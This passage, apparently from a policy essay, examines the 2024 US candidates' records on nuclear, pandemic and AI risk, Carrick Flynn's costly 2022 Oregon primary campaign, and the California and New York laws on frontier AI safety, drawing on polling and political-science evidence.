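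Other Trump supporters thought that strength would deter attacks. A paper reposted as New Geopolitics' *America First, Russia, & Ukraine. Kellog Plan* argued that a tough president could have deterred Russia from invading Ukraine. In Global Security Review's *Joe Cirincione is Wrong about Donald Trump*, James Ragland argued that Russia, China and North Korea together would soon have several times as many nuclear weapons as the United States, and that a larger US arsenal would make an attack less likely.

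Ragland was answering *Trump has a strategic plan for the country* (Cirincione, 2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Cirincione called Biden's nuclear policy terrible and expected Trump's to be much worse. He took Project 2025 as Trump's programme and listed the measures it would bring, including more warheads, a new sea-launched nuclear missile, preparations for nuclear tests and defences against Russian and Chinese missiles. He predicted that each rival would see these measures as a bid for superiority and build more weapons in response, and that allies such as Japan and South Korea might decide to build their own. Ragland called this speculation, since Trump had said he knew nothing about Project 2025.

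ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, made a broader case for Harris, arguing that Trump's foreign policy was far more likely to draw the country into a catastrophic war than to prevent one.

The two sides disagreed mostly about deterrence. Cirincione feared an arms race and Ragland feared weakness, and the Cold War offers examples that support both fears. A voter with no settled view on deterrence had little reason to be more than 60 per cent confident that either candidate was safer.

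### The arguments about pandemics

Scientific American's *Vote for Kamala Harris to Support Science, Health and the Environment* was the magazine's second presidential endorsement in 179 years. Its editors credited the Biden administration with better monitoring of wastewater for viruses and a White House office for pandemic preparedness. Trump had talked of closing that office, and the editors expected him to cut the budgets of the main health agencies. The best evidence in Trump's favor was Operation Warp Speed, his administration's COVID-19 vaccine program, which the editors called a great success.

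Trump's supporters had a second argument, which concerned gain-of-function research. This laboratory work alters an organism to give it new abilities, and a small part of it makes dangerous viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. Trump set out a plan to address the risk in a podcast interview in October 2024. The fullest version of the case appeared after the election, in the Heritage Foundation's *President Trump Should Reinstate President Obama's Moratorium on Risky Biological Research*. It argued that the existing rules covered only viruses already dangerous to people, although scientists can make a harmless one lethal. Reason's *Trump Reportedly Preparing an Executive Order Banning Federal Funding of Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) said that policies under Obama, Trump and Biden had all done little to limit the funding. Even during Obama's pause, US money paid for such work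 on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan.

### What happened

The table compares the clearest forecasts and promises with events.

| Who made it | Forecast or promise | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American | Trump would quickly undo Biden's AI order | He revoked it on his first day | Held |
| Scientific American | He would also undo the CHIPS Act, which subsidises US chipmaking | He asked Congress to repeal it, and Congress did not | Failed |
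| Hammond | Trump's team would take the risks of advanced AI seriously | Few signs in 2025, forceful intervention in 2026 | Held late and in part |
| Cirincione | New missile defences and a sea-launched nuclear missile | Trump ordered the first in January 2025, and Congress put about $2 billion into the second | Held |
| Cirincione | The United States would almost certainly abandon its commitment not to test | Trump announced tests in October 2025, but his energy secretary said they would not involve nuclear explosions | Unsettled |
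| Kennedy and Trump Jr. | Firing US missiles deep into Russia would leave no further step before a nuclear exchange | Ukraine fired them in November 2024 with Biden's permission, and no exchange followed | Failed |
| Trump | He would end the war in Ukraine | The fighting was still going on a year after he took office | Not kept in his first year |
| Trump | He would act on gain-of-function research | He restricted funding in 2025 and again in 2026 | Held |

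More of the testable forecasts came from Trump's critics, because only Trump became president. Nobody can score what his supporters predicted about Harris.

AI policy was the biggest surprise. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed his own, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. His AI adviser was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who opposed most regulation. In July 2025 the administration published an AI Action Plan, which its organising author discussed in an interview with Statecraft. The plan was mostly about speeding up development, but it also included government evaluations of frontier AI for national-security risks. The administration lifted export controls on AI chips and threatened to sue states that regulated AI, according to The Week's *AI*. In spring 2025, Hammond was asked about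 his case for Trump and said it was too soon to tell.

In May 2026 officials were discussing a formal government review of new models. In June Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, a leading AI company, withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

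Biden's order made companies report test results but gave officials no power to block a release, so by mid-2026 Trump's administration had intervened more forcefully than the policy it had scrapped. Hardly anyone on either side had forecast this. It is harder to tell whether it lowered the risk. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials would not disclose how the testing system works, so outsiders cannot judge it. Harris might have achieved more through legislation, but Republicans won the Senate in 2024 and might well have blocked her.

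Events since the election provide little evidence about which candidate was safer on nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Challenges Facing the Next U.S. President* had warned that the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals would expire in February 2026. It expired without a successor, but Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, so Harris might not have secured one either. Trump bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in 2026. This seems to weaken his claim to be the candidate of peace, although his supporters can answer that a nuclear-armed Iran would have been a greater danger.

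Even a term without a nuclear war is almost no evidence that voters chose the safer candidate. With the risks in the nuclear example, a term passes without one 99.8 per cent of the time under one candidate and 99.9 per cent under the other, so a voter who chose the more dangerous candidate would almost certainly never find out.

Trump's appointees were a better guide to what he would do than his denials. He had distanced himself from Project 2025, but he then gave important posts to several people who had written parts of it, as Gizmodo reported soon after the election. His appointees were also a better guide on pandemics than Warp Speed, which suggested he would strongly support new vaccines. He told a rally in October 2024 that he would let Kennedy, a prominent critic of vaccines, "go wild" on health, and then made him health secretary. In August 2025 Kennedy's department cancelled 22 projects,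 worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind Warp Speed's fastest successes. The White House office for pandemic preparedness lost nearly all its staff. Trump also proposed cutting the National Institutes of Health by about 40 per cent, but Congress refused.

Meanwhile Trump kept his promise about laboratories. In May 2025 he signed an order blocking US funding for gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran. AllSides' *Trump keeps promise by signing EO banning federal funding for gain-of-function research* (2025) traced the order to the podcast interview. A wider policy issued in July 2026 ends federal funding for research that meets any of seven criteria for danger, unless an independent outside group reviews and recommends the work (Czopek, *What the heck is 'gain-of-function'?*, 2026).

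Scientists disagree about whether this makes a pandemic less likely. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thinks the benefits of such research do not justify the risks, partly because viruses in nature may not evolve as they do in a laboratory. Felicia Goodrum, a microbiologist at Dartmouth College, replies that most of it carries very little risk and that reviewers already screen the rest. Kristin Matthews of Rice University, quoted by WFAE (2025), fears that a ban would leave doctors without the data to find treatments quickly for the next virus. If Lipsitch is right, Trump lowered the chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic but weakened the country's defences against pandemics from any source, and nobody has a good estimate of which effect is larger.

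### The case of Richard Nixon

In 1968, a voter who wanted to end the US biological weapons programme would have had good reason to prefer the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, who had promoted disarmament in the Senate for years. The Republican, Richard Nixon, had built his career on opposing communism and accused the Democrats of letting US military strength decline, so both his record and his commitments suggested he was less likely to end the programme.

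On 25 November 1969, ten months after taking office, Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited US work on them to defence. He extended the ban to toxins the following February. The decision helped make possible the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

*A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) traces the decision to a policy review that Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had requested. Officials concluded that germ weapons were unreliable and added little for a country with nuclear weapons, while their spread could give poorer states a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The public was already angry about chemical weapons after an apparent nerve-agent leak killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968. None of this depended much on what Nixon had said as a candidate. Humphrey might well have reached the same conclusion, so the surprise does not prove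 that voting for Humphrey would have been a mistake.

Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, offer a reason why hawks sometimes make such moves more easily. When a leader known for toughness proposes a concession, voters infer that the facts favour it, whereas they might attribute the same proposal from a dove to ideology. Ronald Reagan's later turn towards nuclear arms control fits this pattern, and Trump's intervention in AI may be a version of it.

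These are grounds for being less confident about which candidate is safer. Voting for the more hawkish candidate because of them would be rash, since most hawks who promise more weapons go on to build them.

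## A candidate for pandemic prevention: Oregon, 2022

In 2022 a group of donors tried to elect Carrick Flynn, a researcher who called pandemic prevention his first priority, to the House of Representatives. His priorities were plain, whereas in 2024 voters had to guess from a handful of remarks what two candidates would do about catastrophic risks. Flynn ran in Oregon's 6th district, which included Salem, the state capital, and some wealthy suburbs of Portland. The district was new and had no sitting member, and nine Democrats entered the primary, the election in which a US party's voters choose its candidate for the general election.

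### Flynn and his backers

Flynn grew up poor in Oregon and was homeless for a time. He later worked at Georgetown University and contributed to the Biden administration's plan for preventing pandemics, according to Sinhababu (2022), a philosopher who donated to his campaign. The administration wanted to spend $65 billion, and Congress had provided almost none of it. Flynn's supporters thought few members of Congress opposed the plan but nobody treated it as their main job. Flynn promised to assign a full-time staff member to pandemic prevention.

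Most of the money came from Protect Our Future, a super PAC founded in January 2022. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Protect Our Future could also donate to candidates from a separate account, but had not done so by that July. It had raised $28 million by the end of June, $23 million of it from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to FactCheck.org's profile, *Protect Our Future PAC*. Its president had worked for Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group that Bankman-Fried financed and his brother Gabe ran. Flynn and Bankman-Fried were both effective altruists. The contest was the most expensive House primary of that election cycle to date, according to The Economist's *America's costliest House race and the ideology that made it so*.

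ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* lists $10,452,690 that the PAC spent supporting Flynn and $935,705 it spent opposing Andrea Salinas, a state representative. Flynn's campaign and its outside backers spent about $14 million in total, according to Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022).

Salinas won with 26,101 of 70,979 votes, or 36.8 per cent, according to Oregon's official *May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes*. Flynn came second with 13,052, or 18.4 per cent.

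### The price of a seat

After the defeat, one supporter argued that the donors should make the same bet again. Bankman-Fried and others had spent $13 million on what the supporter took to be a 30 per cent chance of winning the primary, and a Democratic nominee would have had an 80 per cent chance in November. The cost of each expected seat was therefore:

$13 million ÷ (0.3 × 0.8) = $54 million

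The $13 million is near enough. Using the full $14 million raises the price to $58 million.

Using the full 30 per cent is a bigger problem, because it attributes Flynn's whole chance of winning to the money. He would have had some chance on an ordinary budget, so the donors bought only the increase. If that chance was 20 per cent, $13 million bought 10 points and the price of a seat was about $163 million. Early in the campaign, people who wanted Flynn to win put his chances at anywhere from 5 to 40 per cent. His two-to-one defeat suggests that the lower guesses were better, though a single result cannot refute a forecast of 30 per cent.

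The 80 per cent figure looks reasonable. Joe Biden would have carried the district by about 13 points in 2020, according to ABC News' *Democrat Andrea Salinas wins reelection in Oregon's 6th District*, and Salinas has now won it three times. But Flynn called the November 2022 contest tight when he asked people to donate to her, and a newcomer might have done worse than she did.

A seat is worth $54 million only if one member out of 435 can change something. One vote seldom decides a bill, so Flynn's supporters were counting on his effort. One of them guessed that electing him might create a 1-in-500 chance of Congress eventually passing something as good as the $65 billion plan. Shulman and Thornley valued one cut in pandemic risk at up to $32 billion a year. If the plan achieved that cut for ten years, its benefits would exceed its cost by roughly $255 billion. A 1-in-500 chance of that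 would be worth $510 million, far more than either price, but a 1-in-5,000 chance would be worth $51 million, less than either. Nobody has evidence that could show which estimate of the chance is more accurate.

The lower figure seems more plausible because Flynn would have spent his first four years in the minority, with little control over what came to a vote. Republicans took the House in November 2022 and kept it in 2024. The donors could have anticipated the 2022 loss, since the president's party usually loses House seats at midterm elections.

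The donors also had to compare Flynn with Salinas, who was likely to vote for the same pandemic bills. Carol Greenough, a participant in an online discussion of the race, asked Salinas about pandemic prevention and reported that Salinas would welcome help with legislation from Flynn or other experts. If Salinas would have done half as much as Flynn with such help, the value of electing Flynn falls by half. The donors could also have paid for that help directly. With $13 million, they could have employed ten lobbyists for five years at $250,000 a year each, who could have lobbied every member of Congress.

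### What campaign money buys

Researchers can measure the effect of campaigning by having a campaign contact a random group of voters and comparing their votes with those of voters it didn't contact. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 such field experiments and found that contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. They then ran nine experiments of their own, in which the average effect was also zero. Contact a few months before an election did persuade people, but the effect had worn off by election day, according to Mother Jones's summary of the paper.

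The likely reason is that most voters in a general election already get the information they want from party labels. Campaigns can do better by finding the voters who are still persuadable. In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, a canvassing group, ran small, early experiments to identify them. In one state, this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition would have.

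Getting existing supporters to turn out is easier. Older experiments with door-knocking and phone calls, summarised by 80,000 Hours, imply a cost of $30 to $100 per extra vote. Researchers who advised 80,000 Hours thought this too low for big races, where voters hear from campaigns constantly. A 2020 paper on television advertising in presidential elections put the cost at $100 to $1,000. Narrowly targeted online advertising has also affected turnout in some groups of voters, according to the literature review in *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (2026).

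Primaries are more promising for a donor than general elections. The candidates all belong to the same party, so voters can't use party labels to choose between them, and Kalla and Broockman expect voters to be easier to persuade, according to HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes*. Primaries also have less advertising. In 2020, Biden's campaign had about $3 per voter in the primaries, while he and Trump, with their allies, had about $30 per voter in the states likely to decide the general election.

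Flynn's side spent about $197 for every vote cast in the primary, counting votes for all candidates. The most extreme case 80,000 Hours had found, a Senate race in Alaska, came to $57. Flynn's backers chose the kind of election in which money works best, but they spent so much that they probably lost most of that advantage.

Studies of past primaries might have encouraged them. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn*, a post on an effective altruism forum, discusses a 2017 paper by the political scientist Adam Bonica, who found that the candidate who raises the most usually wins a contested primary. Flynn's side had about 90 per cent of the money, which on Bonica's curve would mean roughly an 85 per cent chance of winning. But donors like to back likely winners, so popularity may attract money rather than result from it. Flynn's main donor had chosen him for his views on pandemics, so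 that money was not evidence of his popularity in Oregon. The sources of the smaller donations were more informative. By mid-April about 80 per cent of Salinas's itemised donations had come from within the state, compared with 2.5 per cent of Flynn's.

### Average and marginal cost

Willamette Week divided the spending by and for each candidate by the votes counted in the first week.

| Candidate | Final votes | Final share | Spending per vote (early count) |
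|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Salinas | 26,101 | 36.8% | $101 |
| Carrick Flynn | 13,052 | 18.4% | $1,217 |
| Cody Reynolds | 7,951 | 11.2% | $367 |
| Loretta Smith | 7,064 | 10.0% | $41 |
| Matt West | 5,658 | 8.0% | $198 |
| Kathleen Harder | 5,510 | 7.8% | $80 |

Flynn's figure falls to about $1,070 on the final count. Reynolds and West, who come next, funded their own campaigns with cryptocurrency fortunes.

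These are average costs, but a donor needs to know the marginal cost, the cost of one more vote. Suppose Flynn would have won 8,000 votes with a $1 million campaign. The other $13 million then brought in about 5,000 more, at roughly $2,600 each, and the last million may have brought in almost none. A local Democratic organiser recalled seeing three Flynn advertisements in a single hour of television. Many people voted for Salinas because they knew her work in the state legislature, so spending another $101, her average cost per vote, would not reliably have won her another vote.

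The supporter who first appealed for small donations guessed that the first $1 million would raise Flynn's chance of winning the primary by at least 2 percentage points. That was a defensible guess for an unknown candidate with no advertising, but it did not apply to the tenth million, and it applied less to small donors once the super PAC got involved. One early donor wrote in *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* that he might not have given if he had known a PAC was about to spend millions.

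### Why Flynn lost

Flynn had moved back to Oregon in 2020 and had voted in only 2 of the previous 30 elections. He never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city, according to Willamette Week, and he annoyed environmentalists by criticising efforts to protect the northern spotted owl. In a reply to a supporter's post, *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, the local organiser said that federal records showed fewer than 10 donations to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family and more than 750 to Salinas. Salinas was in her third term as a state representative, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had endorsed her (Associated Press, 2022).

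Many people also resented the money. OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district* (2022) reported that nearly everyone was asking why Bankman-Fried cared who won. A rival's campaign manager thought the spending had turned the primary into a referendum on Flynn, whom few voters knew except from television.

In the last week Protect Our Future attacked Salinas, the only time it spent money against a Democrat. The organiser complained that the advertisements treated a $250 donation from a drug company in 2018 as if the company were financing her campaign. The advertisements may have lost Flynn some goodwill, but they can't explain much of a two-to-one defeat. Oregon votes by post, and the PAC reported the first advertisement on 11 May, six days before the deadline, so many people had probably already returned their ballots.

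Weak local ties are harder to separate from resentment of the money. The supporter notes in the post that Protect Our Future also backed more experienced candidates elsewhere, and several won their primaries even though opponents called them tools of the cryptocurrency industry. This suggests that voters will forgive outside money when they already know the candidate. But the PAC spent far less on those races, roughly $2 million at most, and it may have chosen people who were going to win anyway.

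The same post argues that the lessons of the campaign might be worth more than it cost. Its author guesses that over 30 per cent of American effective altruists would have a decent chance of reaching Congress if they committed themselves to a community and practised talking to voters. One second-place finish is very weak evidence for that. The more modest lesson, that candidates should hold local office first, is sound, but the donors could have learned it from any experienced campaigner in Salem without spending $10 million. Some donors did learn it. One wrote in *Coming around to political donations* (June 2026) that Flynn had lost "not for lack of funding", and that having been elected to local office is a very useful sign that voters like a candidate.

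### Should a billionaire choose the issue?

A few months before the primary, Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticised the study of existential risk for depending on a few very rich donors and on moral views that most people do not share, namely the belief that the greatest good lies in a vast, technologically advanced future. Deciding which dangers to accept, and what to give up to avoid them, depends on values, and nobody knows whose values are right. They therefore thought it "highly risky" to give a "tiny minority" privileged influence over humanity's fate, and wanted the public to deliberate on these choices.

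They were writing mainly about scholars, but the objection fits the Oregon race well. One man living in the Bahamas supplied most of the money for a campaign about his own priority, in a district whose voters also wanted a representative to work on abortion rights, schools and the environment. If he had succeeded, other billionaires could have done the same for causes that Flynn's supporters would have hated.

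Sinhababu defended the donations by arguing that cryptocurrency was a useless bubble and pandemic prevention was badly needed, so the money was "trash becoming treasure". A better defence is that people don't need unusual values to want pandemics prevented. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, and most Americans surveyed by Gilens and colleagues put disaster prevention ahead of relief. No organised group demands prevention, as The American Prospect observed, so if rich donors stay out, perhaps nobody will pay to put it on the agenda. Voters also still decided the election, and they rejected Flynn.

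This answers the complaint about the cause but not the one about the methods. Voters can judge a donor's influence only if they know about it, and a donor who thinks the public would support his cause has little reason to hide his part in it. In April 2022 another super PAC, Justice Unites Us, spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white, although it describes its purpose as supporting Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics. Its only donor was Protect Our Future. Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022) reported that the timing let the PAC withhold the donor's name until after the primary, and that the PAC then named the wrong organisation, which it called a typo. Bankman-Fried had also given $6 million to House Majority PAC, a group that is close to the Democratic leadership and backed Flynn, but the donation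 became public only on 20 April.

### The funding and the donors afterwards

Flynn could not have saved the money that first drew his supporters into politics. In 2021 Biden asked Congress for $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, and Guarding Against Pandemics lobbied for it. By August of that year Democrats were considering a $25 billion cut, according to Common Dreams' *'Stunning': Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021). The bill no longer included the $30 billion when it became law as the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022, five months before Flynn could have taken his seat. Congress had also dropped $15 billion for the continuing covid-19 response in March 2022, according to The Week's *A lack of pandemic funding means 'playing with an infectious disease fire'*.

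Congress did pass the PREVENT Pandemics Act that December, creating the White House office for pandemic preparedness. Ezekiel Emanuel, a health-policy professor quoted in Penn Today's *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews*, had complained that the bill did not fix what went wrong with covid-19. Large investments did not follow. In Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic* (2024), Jay Varma, a former director of a pandemic-prevention centre at Cornell, contrasted this with security spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The conservative Heritage Foundation judged in *Preparing Now for the Next Deadly Pandemic* that the country was not much better prepared than in 2019.

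Bankman-Fried had talked of spending up to $1 billion on the 2024 elections. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, a jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors said that he had paid for political donations with his customers' deposits, so some of the money Sinhababu had called trash belonged to those customers. His brother left Guarding Against Pandemics within days of the bankruptcy.

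Some of the smaller donors stayed involved in politics. In autumn 2025 Eric Neyman, who had estimated the value of a swing-state vote in 2024, was assembling a group to rank candidates by how much they would improve the long-term future. The Flynn donor who wrote *Coming around to political donations* read Neyman's analysis and gave to Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, partly because he had already won an election.

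## State laws on advanced AI in California and New York

Before he ran for Congress, Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act. It and California's SB 53 were among the first US laws aimed at possible catastrophes from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Both followed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Legislatures publish their drafts, so readers can compare what campaigners asked for with what they got.

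### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047. Three advocacy groups formally sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode Justice (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, test whether it could cause critical harm, and hire outside auditors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. If a model killed people, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the state could have fined its developer up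 to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, backed the bill, as did Elon Musk and former OpenAI employees. Meta opposed it, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it. In August 2024, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and a perjury penalty and loosened the legal standard for developers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). A smaller state board stayed in the bill. Wiener said the changes took account of requests from Anthropic, which wanted the state to punish companies for causing catastrophes rather than for lapses beforehand. CalMatters (2024) later listed Anthropic among the supporters.

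The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 to 1. The final votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate (FastDemocracy, 2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. These objections can't fully explain the veto, because a year later he signed a law with the same computing threshold and an extra test of company size. The two bills differed much more in what they required of companies.

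### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend an approach. In a June 2025 report, they favoured transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener based SB 53 on some of their recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Every developer the law covers must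 report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It sets no standard for how safe a model has to be.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists 13 late changes to the bill. Legislators cut independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. Several kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.

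More than 50 organisations had registered support, including trade unions, parents' groups and Anthropic. Nine business groups had registered opposition or asked for amendments. Despite the long list of supporters, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's analysis.

### The RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. That version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training, even if they had no revenue. It required them to publish detailed safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model if their own tests found an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines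 could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it, so both sides spent the next six months lobbying Kathy Hochul. The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed a campaign for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on online advertisements against RAISE and other New York bills. Unions, some start-ups and Hinton supported the bill, and more than 150 parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign it unchanged, as The Tech Oversight Project (2025) noted. Both sides also raised money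 for her re-election.

In December Hochul crossed out the whole bill and substituted text almost identical to SB 53, people who had seen the document told Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). She signed RAISE on 19 December after agreeing on a compromise with legislators, and signed the final wording on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Version | Developers with the main duties | Ban on releasing dangerous models | Maximum fine |
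|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Yes | 10% of computing cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | No | $1 million |
| RAISE, June 2025 | Over $100 million in computing costs | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE, final | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

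RAISE still goes further than SB 53 in a few ways. It keeps the 72-hour deadline, requires companies to describe their safety plans in detail, and creates an office, funded by the developers, that can write further rules. But New York State Senate's *S. 8828* applies the fines for missing reports only to large developers, so a laboratory with a huge model and no revenue must report an incident but would not face those fines for failing to do so.

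### What the polls measured

Shelter (2025), in *NEW POLL*, reported that 84 per cent of New York voters supported RAISE and 8 per cent opposed it. His firm, Beacon Research, interviewed 1,002 registered voters online in May 2025. The article, which is sponsored content, does not give the exact question but describes a law that makes companies test for catastrophic risks before release and put reasonable safeguards in place if they find any. The final law, which Hochul signed, has a weaker requirement that companies publish how they handle such risks, so the 84 per cent figure does not measure support for it.

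Polls on SB 1047 show how much wording matters. In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described safety tests and liability for catastrophes, included an argument from each side, and found 59 per cent in favour and 20 per cent against. In August, Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. Rosenblatt told respondents that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. He did not mention the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent, or that it covered only models costing more than $100 million. According to The American Prospect, Wiener called this a push poll, meaning a survey designed to produce a particular answer.

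The most useful poll on SB 1047 used questions agreed on by the head of the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, and Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of it. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that in September 2024, 62 per cent of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it after being given both sides' arguments. When the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, the lead shrank to 48 per cent in favour and 33 per cent against.

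So a majority of Californians probably did favour the bill once somebody had explained it to them, but the institute itself said that AI had low salience, meaning that voters gave it little weight beside other issues. Beacon also found 86 per cent support for Hochul's plan to cut car insurance rates, according to PoliticsNY's *New statewide poll* (2026), and drivers notice their premiums every year. Almost two-thirds of Beacon's respondents said that they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who backed RAISE, but people readily say this about any measure they have just endorsed. When Hochul weakened the bill in 2025, she had little reason to expect that many voters would remember.

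### Whose preferences become policy

The best-known study of the gap between polls and policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy and checked whether each change happened within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among those at the 90th percentile, and scored the positions of powerful interest groups.

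In a single statistical model that included all three on comparable scales, the estimated effect was 0.76 for affluent opinion, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03, or practically nothing, for middle-income opinion. Even changes that about 80 per cent of the public favoured happened only 43 per cent of the time.

Critics have weakened the first of these findings. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things (their preferences correlate at 0.78), which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. In 2015 Omar Bashir used simulated data to show that the method can badly underestimate the middle group's influence. The model also explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same proposals in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185. The affluent got their way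 on 53 per cent of those and the middle group on 47 per cent.

This criticism largely does not affect the result for interest groups. However, Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found little relation between which side had more resources and which side won. Policy usually stayed the same, which helps those who want to stop a bill.

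The closest evidence on state laws is *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), in which Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public opinion on 39 policies in every state. Policy responded to opinion, but it matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. It matched more often on issues that got more public attention. By that standard, the veto of a popular but obscure bill was not unusual.

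All of these studies mainly record whether a policy exists. They would count RAISE as a victory for the 84 per cent, although it had lost the release ban and most of the fines. On technical subjects, organised interests may mostly influence details like these, which few voters follow. Organised interests were also divided over SB 53, with Anthropic and the unions on one side and the main technology trade groups on the other.

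### Federal pre-emption

Companies that fail to block a state law can still ask the federal government to pre-empt it, which means overriding it with federal law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A poll by Common Sense Media, *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI*, had found that 59 per cent of voters opposed the moratorium, and that Republicans opposed it by 50 per cent to 31. Public opinion may have contributed, but the moratorium also threatened the powers of state politicians in both parties, who have far better access to senators than most voters do.

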